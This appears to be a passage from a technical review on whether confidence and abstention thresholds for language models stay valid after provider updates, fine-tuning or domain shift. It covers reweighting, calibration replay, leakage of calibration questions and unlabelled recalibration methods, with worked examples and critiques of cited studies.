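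Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little less than one per year for each endpoint monitored. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which suggests that a hosted version can stay stable for months, although the test would have missed small changes. They could not confirm what had happened in any of the cases. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two others didn't reply.

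Most customers can't repeat this check or use token probabilities as a confidence score. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% returned token probabilities, and only for the 20 most likely tokens at most. Customers of the other endpoints have to rely on scores such as agreement among samples or the confidence a model states in words.

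Behaviour can change along with the probabilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But some apparent change is only noise. The same paper cites an older comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023, in which a single version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again.

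None of these studies of hosted models tested an abstention threshold. They show that a model's scores and behaviour can change while its name stays the same, but they don't measure how many more wrong answers a customer who kept an old threshold would have received.

Even a version that never changes is available only until the provider retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. A customer could have moved to Bedrock to postpone switching to a newer model. But the move would have been a reason to check the threshold, because two hosts can serve the same model with different filters or numerical precision.

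## Does a threshold carry over to a new subject area?

Developers often fine-tune a model because the questions it receives are about to change. For example, a company that wants its customer-service model to answer legal questions will train it on legal material. If the company keeps the old threshold, the model and the questions will have changed since that threshold was set, so the model part and the data part of the coverage loss can both be large.

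The later fine-tunes by Saeed and colleagues worked this way. The old thresholds had made the system abstain on every general customer request. With a new threshold set on 160 graded requests, the larger model answered 67.0% of them, and 3.5% of those answers were wrong. The smaller model answered 44.5%, and 4.5% of its answers were wrong. A new threshold did not help with banking requests, where the system still answered none, or with financial tweets, where the larger model answered only 7.3% and got about 6 of those 22 answers wrong.

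Most transfer experiments keep the model fixed and change only the questions, which isolates the data part.

### From one dataset to another

Salem and colleagues, whose prompt and precision tests the previous section described, set a threshold on MMLU-Pro and used it on ARC Challenge, with the same 10% risk budget. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Questions used to set the threshold | ARC questions answered |
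|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 28.8% |
| 50 from ARC | 27.7% |
| 100 from ARC | 55.9% |
| 250 from ARC | 68.2% |
| 500 from ARC | 70.4% |

Calibrating on 50 graded questions from the new dataset gave about the same participation as using the whole old calibration set, and 100 questions gave nearly twice as much. With only 25, the system answered nothing. At a failure allowance of 5%, the Clopper–Pearson limit for 28 right answers and no errors is 10.1%, which is over the error budget, so no threshold can pass until the model has given at least 29 answers without a mistake. The results for this pair cover only participation, so they show that the old threshold excluded many good answers but not whether it kept errors within the budget.

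For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the system with the MMLU-Pro threshold answered no ARC questions. There was probably no threshold to carry over, since Salem and colleagues' appendix shows that both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro wrong and that the system answered no MMLU-Pro questions either. This explanation is simpler than Salem and colleagues' interpretation that these models' scores differ more between the two datasets.

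Participation was also zero in the move from NQ Open to TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions without answer options. The paper concludes that such datasets are incompatible for threshold transfer, but the experiment provides little evidence about transfer. Participation stayed at zero even with 500 graded TriviaQA questions, so the model or its confidence score was too weak for any threshold to pass.

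When a working threshold existed for one dataset, it often failed on another. Kotte tested 16 transfers between datasets in which the model's overall error rate on the new dataset was above the target. In 14 of them, the old threshold failed to bring the error rate down to the target.

A single threshold can also be too loose for one new field and too strict for another. Saeed and colleagues applied one threshold to three new fields before any training on them. Qwen3-4B answered 66.5% of the general exam questions, and 16.0% of its answers were wrong, which exceeded the 10% error budget. With the same threshold, it answered none of the banking requests or financial tweets.

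A threshold can fail on a new task partly because the number of answer options differs. A top probability of 0.5 is no better than chance with two options but well above chance with 77, the number in the banking task. Saeed and colleagues compared a threshold on the top probability with one on a learned score that also uses the lead over the second option and the number of options. In 27 tests on changed questions, Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the budget 15 times with the top probability and 5 times with the learned score. For Qwen3-4B, the counts were 5 and 3.

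Some thresholds do carry over safely. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, stayed within its 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers between datasets, and the exception reached only 15.5%. Its thresholds had left a wide margin below the limit on the original data, which was enough to cover most of the change. The transferred thresholds were inefficient, though, and carried no guarantee. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds between two benchmarks of long factual answers, LongFact and FactScore, and error rates stayed broadly near their targets. Setting a threshold stricter than necessary can therefore give some protection when the subject area changes, but an operator cannot know in advance how much margin the new area will need.

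### Harder and easier questions in the same subject

A threshold can fail even when the subject stays the same. Salem and colleagues sorted the ARC questions, which are all school science, into three equal groups by difficulty. They set the threshold on an equal mix of the three and tested it on a mix that was half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy.

The first test defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, so a shift towards hard questions was automatically a shift towards low confidence scores. That definition alone could have produced the result, so a repeat of the test defined difficulty by another model's confidence instead. The table gives the share of trials in which more than 10% of the answered questions were wrong.

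| Model | No shift | Harder mix, by own confidence | Harder mix, by another model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

The effect remained after the check, though it shrank for Qwen3-4B and grew for the other two models. The 47% violation rate sounds worse than it is because it counts violations of any size. Qwen3-4B's average error rate rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, still just inside the budget, so many of the trials that exceeded the budget probably did so only slightly. Using separate thresholds for each difficulty group reduced the violation rate to between 0% and 2% for Qwen and Llama.

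A threshold can fail differently depending on whether the new questions are harder or easier. When Salem and colleagues set Qwen3-4B's threshold on easy questions only and tested it on hard ones, again with another model defining difficulty, 23.3% of the answers were wrong. When they set it on hard questions and tested it on easy ones, the system answered nothing. A threshold set on the easy questions would have let it answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

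The system calibrated on hard questions probably answered no easy ones because no threshold passed on the hard questions. It also answered nothing when Salem and colleagues calibrated and tested it on hard questions alone. They argue instead that a threshold suited to hard questions is too strict for easy ones. That can't be right in this test, because "easy" meant that the model was more confident, so any threshold loose enough to admit one hard question would have admitted every easy one. Under either explanation, calibrating on hard questions is safe but can leave the operator with a system that never answers.

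### Reweighting the calibration questions

If only the mix of questions has changed, the operator can correct for it without grading anything new. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this covariate shift, which means that some kinds of question become more common but the relation between a question and its right answer stays the same. The operator does this by weighting each calibration question in proportion to how common its kind has become.

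Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, work this out for questions that fall into known groups, such as subject areas. Let r be the share of incoming questions that belong to a group, and n the number of calibration questions from that group. Each of those calibration questions gets the weight

w = r / n.

The weights add up to 1 over the whole calibration set. The new cutoff, called a weighted quantile, is the smallest value t for which

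(total weight of the calibration questions with a nonconformity score at or below t) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose an operator wants 90% coverage and has 800 general and 200 legal calibration questions, but now expects 30% of incoming questions to be general and 70% to be legal. Each general calibration question gets a weight of 0.3/800 = 0.000375, and each legal one gets 0.7/200 = 0.0035, about nine times as much. The scores in this invented example are as follows.

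| Cutoff | General scores at or below it | Legal scores at or below it | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 752 of 800 (94%) | 148 of 200 (74%) | 90% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 776 of 800 (97%) | 174 of 200 (87%) | 95% | 90% |

Without weights, the operator would choose 0.70 and cover only about 80% of the true answers in the new mix. The weighted quantile, 0.85, brings coverage back to 90%. That figure is an average over the mix, and coverage for legal questions alone is only 87%.

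Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus the largest weight of any single question. Here that is 90% minus 0.35 points, or 89.65%. If the operator estimates the mix from m incoming questions whose groups are known, the guarantee falls by at most another 1/(m + 1), which is 0.1 points for 999 questions. These losses are small because the operator has to estimate only a few proportions.

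The method can't help with a field that is missing from the calibration set. Bhattacharyya and Barber treat such a field as if all its scores were infinite. If the field makes up more than 10% of the traffic and the target is 90%, the cutoff also becomes infinite, and every prediction set contains every option. An operator has to collect some graded questions from a new field before using the method there.

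Weights can also be set per question instead of per group. Salem and colleagues weighted each MMLU-Pro question by their estimate of how much more common its type would be in ARC. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's participation from 28.8% to 37.8% without any graded ARC answers, though 100 graded answers worked much better. Estimating so many weights is riskier. When the weights average 1, coverage can fall by up to half the average error in the weights, according to an earlier bound that Bhattacharyya and Barber cite.

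### Estimating the mix for a model that keeps training

An operator often doesn't know which fields the incoming questions come from. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, deal with this for models that train on one field after another. Zhou and Cheng had posted a first version in October 2025. Their method has five steps:

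1. After training on a field, set aside 1,000 of its questions to locate the field and another 1,000 to calibrate.
2. Turn each question into a vector with a text encoder, and average the vectors of a field to get its centre. Assign every incoming question to the nearest centre.
3. Use the calibration questions, whose fields are known, to measure how often this assignment goes wrong, and correct the counts of incoming questions.
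4. Reweight the calibration questions to match the estimated mix, or resample them in those proportions.
5. Recompute the cutoffs, including the one for refusing to answer.

The correction in step 3 solves a small system of equations. Suppose the assignment puts 90% of general questions in the general group, along with 20% of legal questions by mistake, and that 410 of 1,000 incoming questions land in that group. If g is the true number of general questions, then 0.9g + 0.2(1,000 − g) = 410, so g is 300.

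For step 4, Zhou and Cheng weight each question by its field's estimated share, without dividing by the number of calibration questions in that field. This works in their case because every field has 1,000 calibration questions. In the example with 800 general and 200 legal questions, this method would give the legal questions 37% of the total weight instead of 70%.

The refusal rule relies on agreement among sampled answers. The system groups the answers by similarity and computes their normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree and close to 1 when they are scattered. If the entropy is high, the system refuses. If it is doubtful, the system adds "can't answer" to the set of candidate answers, and otherwise it gives an ordinary prediction set. (The published inequalities, taken literally, would refuse questions with low entropy. The text and diagram describe the opposite, so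 two of the symbols are probably swapped.)

Zhou and Cheng call a question answerable if at least one sampled answer is right, and r is now the share of such questions in the calibration set. They split the error allowance in two. α₀ is the share of unanswerable questions that the system may fail to mark as such, and α₁ is the share of answerable questions that it may wrongly refuse. The two are tied together so that the total stays at α:

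α₁ = (1 − r)(α − α₀) / (r(1 − α)).

With α at 10%, α₀ at 5% and r at 80%, the system may wrongly refuse 1.4% of answerable questions. If the model forgets an old field and r drops to 60%, this rises to 3.7%. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the one that gives the smallest prediction sets on the calibration data.

Zhou and Cheng tested this on Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They divided TriviaQA by keyword into five fields, trained the models on each field in turn, and then tested them on mixes of 3,000 questions from one field and 200 to 500 from each of the others. Without a correction, coverage fell below the target when most questions came from entertainment, a hard field, and rose above it when most came from geography, an easy one. Both reweighting and resampling brought coverage close to the target. The estimated counts in these mixes were off by 1% to 11%, with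 the larger errors in the small fields, where they hardly affect the total. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose fields overlap more, errors reached 24%.

The prediction sets were often too large to act on. At a 95% target, the reweighted sets for Llama-3.1-8B contained an average of 10.5 candidates in the entertainment-heavy mix and 4.3 in the geography-heavy one. At 90%, they contained 3.7 and 2.5. Zhou and Cheng measured coverage and set size, not the error rate of a system that gives one answer or abstains. They think the geography questions were easier because the model had trained on that field last, so in their view a question's difficulty depends partly on the order of training.

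### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting by subject assumes that the model behaves the same way within each subject as it did during calibration. This assumption can fail, as it did in the ARC experiment. All the questions there belong to one subject, so subject weights would have been equal and left the threshold unchanged, even though the harder mix of questions raised the error rate.

The Clopper–Pearson rule, which operators can use to limit selective risk directly, counts each question once and doesn't apply to weighted counts. Copying a legal question nine times doesn't solve this, because the copies aren't independent evidence. A simple alternative is to discard questions until the mix is right. In the invented example, the operator would keep all 200 legal questions and a random 86 of the general ones, and set the threshold on those 286. The smaller set makes it harder for any threshold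 to pass.

The more important assumption is that all the scores come from the model now in use. Suppose legal training makes the model worse at general questions, so that only 80% of the scores on those questions fall at or below 0.85, instead of 97%, while the legal scores stay the same. Coverage in the new mix is then 84.9%, not 90%. Reweighting the old scores corrects for the change in the mix of questions, but it can't reveal this drop in coverage because the old scores contain no information about the new model.

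After each round of training, Zhou and Cheng have the new model answer the calibration questions again, which for the five TriviaQA fields means sampling several answers to each of 5,000 questions. They would prefer to sample the answers once and reuse them, but say this isn't feasible because models from different stages of training don't produce exchangeable scores. They suggest that future work might estimate the difference from the number of training steps or the order of the fields.

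## Can the old calibration questions be used again?

After an update, an operator can usually keep the calibration questions and their reference answers, but has to run the questions through the new model, as Zhou and Cheng did after each round of training. This saves the work of writing and checking new questions, which takes expert time in fields such as law and medicine. But reuse is safe only under certain conditions, and if they aren't met, the threshold tends to be too permissive.

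### Scores, questions and grades

The old confidence scores came from the old model, so they can't set a threshold for the new one. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* recommends rerunning the calibration procedure periodically on fresh data from the updated agent.

The questions and answer key don't depend on the model. On a multiple-choice question, the new model gives each option a probability, and the key shows whether the most probable option is right. The operator only has to check that the key is still correct, since some answers, such as tax rates, can change from year to year.

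Grades of free-form answers are harder to reuse, because each grade applies to one particular text. If the old model correctly explained how two drugs interact and the new model leaves out a warning, the old passing grade doesn't apply to the new answer. An old grade carries over only if the new answer means the same as the old one, and someone has to grade the remaining new answers.

Many operators have another language model do the grading, and its provider may have updated it too. Suppose the new model gives 1,000 answers, 120 of them wrong, and a more lenient version of the grader passes 50 of the wrong ones. The measured error rate is 7%, so the system seems to meet a 10% limit even though its true error rate is 12%. To check for this, the operator can still use old answers whose grades people have checked, by having the updated grader mark them again and seeing whether its grades have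 changed.

### Questions that leak into training

Once the new model has scored the old questions, they give a valid threshold if:

- the developer kept them, and close copies of them, out of training;
- they still resemble the questions that users ask, or the operator can correct for a known change in the mix by reweighting;
- the results on them did not influence which version the developer released.

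A model that has trained on a question is likely to answer it correctly and with high confidence. If the training data included calibration questions, the system will therefore look more reliable on the calibration set than it is for users. Suppose an operator has 400 calibration questions, and 200 of them were also in the fine-tuning data. The model has memorised those 200 and answers them all correctly, with confidence close to 100%. The other 200 are representative of users' questions. The risk budget is 10%, and the operator tests two thresholds at a failure allowance of 5% each.

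| Threshold | Wrong answers, clean half | Wrong answers, leaked half | Measured error rate | Clopper–Pearson limit | Error rate for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7 of 120 | 0 of 200 | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.60 | 22 of 160 | 0 of 200 | 6.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |

Both thresholds pass, so the operator picks 0.60 because it lets the system answer more questions. Users then get wrong answers 13.8% of the time. With 400 clean questions and the same error rates, only 0.80 would have passed, with a limit of about 9.0%.

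For prediction sets, a theoretical result from October 2026 shows how bad a leak can get. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, study decisions made in several stages, where the scores for a later stage may be refitted on calibration cases from an earlier one. Suppose u of the calibration cases influenced the scores, f did not, and the cutoff is the r-th smallest score overall. In the worst case, refitting has pushed all u scores below all the others. The cutoff is then only the (r − u)-th smallest of the clean scores, and coverage is

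(r − u)/(f + 1).

With 200 questions and a 90% target, r is 181. If 20 questions leaked, coverage can fall to 161/181, or 89.0%. If 100 leaked, it can fall to 81/101, or 80.2%, and if all 200 leaked, no coverage is guaranteed. An operator who knows which questions leaked should discard them.

### Evidence from image models

The direct tests of this mistake come from image classifiers. In *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) worked with CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. CLIP can do this without training on the task, but a little training usually helps. They used the labelled calibration images to train a small set of weights on top of CLIP's outputs, then set the cutoff on those same images (described in the paper's supplement). Coverage missed its target on photographs of aircraft and on textures.

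*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on nine medical tasks, with up to 16 labelled images per category. Training was clearly worthwhile, since it raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 points and made the prediction sets smaller. But coverage fell because the cutoff was set on the same images that the classifier had just learned from.

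Both studies also found ways to use the same images twice. In the CLIP study, the alternative method adjusts the outputs for the calibration and test images together, without using the label of any individual image. Average coverage over 15 datasets stayed at 90%, and the average set shrank from 5.5 categories to 4.4. Coverage held because the method treats calibration and test images alike, which keeps their scores exchangeable.

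The medical study used full conformal prediction, which retrains the classifier for every new image and every label that the image might have, so that the new image is treated the same way as the calibration images. This took about 30 milliseconds per image on one dataset with a fast approximate method, compared with at least 2.8 seconds with ordinary training. Both figures are for a small layer on top of a frozen model. Applying the same method to a full language model would mean fine-tuning it four times to answer one four-option question, which is impractical.

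The remaining option is to split the labelled data, using one part for training and the other for calibration. This keeps the threshold valid but makes it less precise. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) reports tests of this approach on 11 image datasets. With half the labelled images in each part, average coverage still met the 90% target, but it varied about 20% more between random draws than when all the images were used for calibration.

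### Choosing a version with the same questions

A calibration set can also become misleading even if no model is trained on it. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of a model during fine-tuning and releases one that passes the Clopper–Pearson test on the calibration questions. If every version has an error rate just above the budget, each has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one version passing would be up to 65%. The actual chance is lower because all ten versions answer the same questions, but it is still above the 10% that the operator intended. The developer can avoid this by choosing the version on other questions, or by testing each version with a 1% failure allowance instead of 10%.

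Redrawing the calibration questions until the result looks good causes the same problem. By the formula in *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026), someone who draws 20 calibration sets of 200 questions and keeps the one that gives the smallest prediction sets will get coverage of about 86% instead of 90%. The paper's remedy is to round every cutoff up to the next value on a grid fixed in advance. With a suitable grid, most draws then give the same cutoff, so redrawing gains little.

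Over a series of updates, developers can also adapt to the questions without meaning to. If one version fails and they change the training data in response, the next version depends on the calibration results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrated the danger of consulting one held-out set repeatedly and presented a method that limits the problem by restricting how much analysts learn from each check.

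*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) applies a similar idea to approving updates. If developers learn only whether each version passed, their possible choices form a tree that branches in two at every decision. Ten decisions in a row can lead to up to 1,023 different tests. Dividing the failure allowance by 1,023 would cover all of them, but hardly any threshold would pass, so the paper develops less conservative corrections.

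These precautions are unnecessary if a routine resets the threshold after each update and nobody uses the results to decide how to train the model or which version to release. When the results influence training, Yang and colleagues would use a fresh calibration set after each refit.

Even then, any chance bias in a calibration set remains for as long as the operator reuses it. If its 200 questions happen to be easier than users' questions, the threshold will be too loose after this update and probably after the next one too. A guarantee that holds only on average across possible calibration sets allows this. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) raises the same point about using one set for many predictions.

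One solution is to add a safety margin to the average nonconformity score. On an image classifier with 5,000 calibration images, the average was 0.158. Adding 0.02 gives 0.178, which exceeds the true average with about 98% probability. If it does, Markov's inequality implies that at most 20% of scores are above 0.178/0.2 = 0.89, so a cutoff of 0.89 gives at least 80% coverage. This guarantee is very cautious, since the classifier's first choice alone was right on 86% of test images and no prediction set was empty. The guarantee also applies to many predictions by one model, not to thresholds for a series of models. An operator who expects 12 updates could instead divide the allowed probability of failure by 12 and replace some of the calibration questions from time to time.

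### Calibration replay

Shihab and colleagues, who measured the large coverage losses under old thresholds, propose a routine for models that learn one task after another. They call it calibration replay:

1. For each new task, set aside m questions with known answers, and never train on them. The study used 200.
2. Fine-tune the model on the rest of the task's data.
3. Have the updated model score the stored questions from every task so far.
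4. For each task, set a new cutoff from the scores of the true answers, as in split conformal prediction. With 200 questions and a 90% target, this is the 181st smallest score.
5. When a user asks a question, apply the cutoff for the task it belongs to.

The method stores 1,600 questions for eight tasks and adds no computation to training. The abstract's claim that it needs less than 1% of the memory of experience replay doesn't match the paper's own figures. The paper puts 1% experience replay at roughly 100,000 examples, and 1,600 is 1.6% of that. With the 10,000 training examples per task that the paper reports, a 1% sample from eight tasks would be only 800 examples, half as many as the method stores.

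The guarantee follows from the rank argument for split conformal prediction, applied after training has finished:

1. Treat the updated model as fixed. It may be any model that training could have produced.
2. The 200 stored questions and a user's new question come from the same population, and training used none of them. Knowing the model therefore gives no clue as to which of the 201 is the user's.
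3. The same model scores all 201 true answers, so the scores are exchangeable.
4. By the rank argument, a cutoff at the 181st score then covers the true answer with a probability of at least 181/201, or just over 90%.

The proof makes no assumption about how far the weights moved, so it avoids the problems with Shihab and colleagues' bound on the model part of the loss. It fails at step 2 if a question has leaked or if what users ask has changed.

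The same reasoning works for an abstention threshold, although Shihab and colleagues tested only prediction sets. The operator has the new model answer the stored questions, grades the answers and applies the Clopper–Pearson rule to each task separately.

Shihab and colleagues conclude that a stale threshold caused the losses and that the models had not irreparably lost any ability. Restored coverage alone can't show that the ability survived, because even a model that has forgotten the task and guesses at random would reach 90% coverage by keeping nearly every option. They would also have to report set sizes or participation.

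### Other ways to reset the threshold

Shihab and colleagues compared calibration replay with several alternatives on Llama-3 8B, using the mixed stress-test sequence.

| Repair | What it does after an update | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the old cutoffs | 33.1 |
| Last task only | Sets one cutoff for all tasks on the newest task's questions | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling | Fits a temperature for each task on its stored questions | 11.4 |
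| Pooled | Sets one cutoff on the stored questions from all tasks | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay | Sets a cutoff for each task on its 200 stored questions | 1.8 |
| Large fresh set | Sets a cutoff for each task on 1,000 new questions | 1.1 |

The current model's scores are useful even when they come from the wrong task. A cutoff set using only the newest task removed more than half of the loss. Temperature scaling did slightly better, but it chooses one number to make a task's probabilities as accurate as possible overall, which doesn't necessarily put the cutoff in the right place.

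Replay worked nearly as well as the large fresh set with a fifth as many questions per task (the paper's figure is less than a tenth). In other tests, replay cut the average loss across five models and seven classification sequences from 20.6 points to about 1.5. On Pythia-1.4B, it cut the standard deviation between task orders from 4.1 points to 0.3.

A pooled cutoff does worse because it guarantees coverage only for the mixture, as does the cutoff pooled over serving configurations. If half the stored questions come from an easy task and half from a hard one, a cutoff that covers 98% of the true answers on the easy task and 82% on the hard one meets a 90% target exactly. A pooled abstention threshold has the same weakness. If the system answers equally many questions from each task, an overall error rate of 10% can mean 4% on one task and 16% on the other.

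Shihab and colleagues prove that a task's shortfall under pooling can't exceed the total variation distance between its questions and the pool. For eight equally large tasks with no questions in common, this distance is 87.5 points, so under this bound coverage on one task could fall to 2.5%. Counting the misses gives a tighter limit. If 10% of the pool is missed and all the misses belong to one task, that task loses 80% of its true answers, leaving 20% coverage. The measured loss of 5.6 points is far smaller than either limit.

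Pooling still makes sense when the system can't identify which task a question belongs to, or when a task has too few questions for its own threshold. The operator then has to accept that the hardest task may exceed the error budget.

### What does the reported loss measure?

The theorem guarantees average coverage of at least 90% with any number of stored questions, so the average loss should be zero or slightly negative. But Shihab and colleagues report a loss of 4.8 points with 50 questions per task, and smaller losses with more questions.

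| Stored questions per task | Average coverage by the theorem | Expected gap from 90%, up or down (points) | Reported loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.2% | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 90.1% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 90.05% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 90.02% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 90.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

"Loss" most likely means the typical gap on a single task, so 93% coverage on one task doesn't cancel out 87% on another. The pooling result supports this reading. A pooled cutoff covers about 90% of the mixture, so if gaps could cancel out, its loss would be close to zero, not 5.6 points.

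The expected gaps in the table come from a known result, which Papamichalis and colleagues also use. When scores vary continuously, the actual coverage of a cutoff ranked kth among m calibration scores follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution. The standard deviation of this coverage is 4.1 points with 50 questions and 0.9 points with 1,000.

Chance doesn't explain the pattern well. Even if the figure for 50 questions came from only ten independent sets, their average coverage would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Leaked questions don't explain it well either, because if a constant share had leaked, the loss would not disappear as the set grew.

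But the reported loss falls eightfold between 50 and 1,000 questions, whereas the law predicts a little more than fourfold. Shihab and colleagues attribute the fast decline to the smoothness of the score distribution, but that can't be the reason, since the law is the same for every continuous distribution. Replay with 1,000 stored questions lost 0.6 points while the fresh set of 1,000 lost 1.1, which is also odd, because the two procedures are statistically identical if the stored questions really stayed out of training. Either the results vary more than the reported margins of 0.2 points suggest, or Shihab and colleagues calculated the two figures differently.

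The conflicting figures for accuracy loss under replay, 8 and 1.9 points, also make it unclear whether the paper compared the repairs under the same conditions. This probably matters little for coverage, because Shihab and colleagues report that replay brought the coverage loss to within two points when combined with each of the ten methods they tried.

If this reading is right, coverage after a loss of 1.8 points with 200 questions is roughly as likely to be above 90% as below, rather than always 88.2%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu warn that with a small calibration set, a user who asks for 90% may get closer to 85%. Only a guarantee with a stated probability of failure limits that risk.

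## What can be done before the new model's answers have been graded?

Confidence scores alone cannot show how often a new model is wrong. The operator also needs grades, which can be slow to arrive for free-form answers and may not exist for a new field. Until the answers are graded, the operator has only the new model's answers and scores.

Suppose two new models, A and B, give exactly the same confidence scores on 1,000 ungraded questions, with 600 scores of 0.80 or more. Model A gets 48 of those 600 questions wrong and model B gets 150 wrong, so selective risk at that threshold is 8% for A and 25% for B. Any method that uses only the scores has to set the same threshold for both. At 0.80, model B exceeds a 10% risk limit, but a threshold strict enough for B would needlessly withhold some of A's correct answers.

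*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, ICML 2026) proves a limit of this kind for prediction sets. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of K options, whatever the question. A set of k options then contains it with probability k/K, so 90% coverage requires sets that average at least 0.9K options, or 3.6 out of 4. No one can rule this case out using ungraded questions, so a method guaranteed to reach 90% coverage in every case has to return sets this large, even when the model is good. By the same reasoning, a system that gives single answers can never answer if it must guarantee a selective risk of at most 10% in every case.

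*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that no way of estimating accuracy from ungraded data works for every kind of change, so a useful method has to assume something about the change. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) estimates error rates without labels, but it has to assume that certain parts of the data are independent of each other once the right answer is known.

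### Running both models on the same questions

If the old model is still available, the operator can run both models on the same recent questions. If the new model answers many more of them at the old threshold, as in the earlier sharpening example where the count rose from 600 to 850, the threshold no longer has the same effect. Comparing the two models' score distributions can also reveal changes away from the threshold. Neither comparison shows whether the answers got better or worse.

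Disagreements are more informative, because two models that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. Suppose the old system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and its 10% guarantee still holds for them, so at most about 60 of its answers are wrong. The new system answers 620, and 560 of its answers match the old system's. At most about 60 of the matching answers can be wrong, and all 60 of the others could be, so selective risk is at most about 120/620, or 19.4%. This limit doesn't contradict Doula's result, because it relies on the old model's grades and on the assumption that the questions haven't changed.

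The operator could tighten the limit by grading only the 60 answers that don't match. If 9 of them are wrong, the limit falls to 69/620, or 11.1%. But when the models disagree often, the limit is too loose to be of much use. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions and found a median disagreement of 28.9% on medical exam questions and 46.7% on mathematics problems.

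### Using the older model as a reference

A well-calibrated older model can also help correct the new model's confidence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called DACA in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. It runs a pretrained model and a post-trained one on the same ungraded questions and keeps only those on which both choose the same option. It then uses these questions to fit a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the pretrained model's.

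DACA leaves out questions on which the two models disagree, because the older model's confidence there is in a different answer. Matching the new model's confidence to it makes the new model underconfident and can push the fitted temperature up without limit. The DACA paper says the temperature rises without limit on any question where the older model gives the new model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. That is true with two options but not always with more. *SupportCal* gives the exact condition, which depends on the new model's raw scores for all the options.

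For Gemma-3-12B, DACA cut the average calibration error over 57 exam subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, while a temperature fitted on the small graded sets available reached 0.097. The reference model can come from another developer. Using pretrained Gemma-3-12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's error on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. *SupportCal* also includes the disagreements, but gives them smaller weights based on how much the older model and other pretrained models support the new answer. This lowered the average error across 12 models on the medical questions from 0.067 to 0.051.

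These are the most relevant ungraded tests because the language model itself changed, but they don't show that an old threshold can be kept. Answers above any given threshold were more accurate after DACA, but lowering an overconfident model's scores makes the same threshold stricter, so part of the gain may come from answering fewer questions. The method also relies on the older model being well calibrated, which an operator replacing one post-trained model with another can't assume. The operator could first correct the older model using its existing grades, but these experiments didn't try that.

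An operator without a reference model could estimate the new model's confidence from agreement among its own samples. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this and reports lower calibration error than three other methods that need no graded answers, averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset.

### Quantile matching

Quantile matching ignores the meaning of the scores and keeps participation constant:

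1. Run the old and new models on the same ungraded questions.
2. Count the share that the old system answers.
3. Sort the new model's confidence scores and set the threshold so that the same share passes.

In the sharpening example, matching gives a threshold of 0.941, which restores the old 600 answers. This works because the ranking and the accuracy are unchanged. The other rows of this table, whose numbers are invented, show what happens when either changes.

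| Effect of the update | Answered | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the scale of the scores | 600 | 48 | 8% |
| Worsens the ranking, same accuracy | 600 | 75 | 12.5% |
| Lowers accuracy | 600 | 96 | 16% |
| Raises accuracy | 600 | 12 | 2% |

Participation is 60% in every row, so the operator can't tell these cases apart without grades. In the last case the system stays within its budget but probably abstains more than it needs to.

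The operator has to run both models on the same questions. Suppose the old model answered 60% of last year's questions, and this year's are harder. Matching that rate on this year's questions would lower the threshold until the new model answered 60% of them, including many hard ones on which the old model, with its old threshold, might have abstained.

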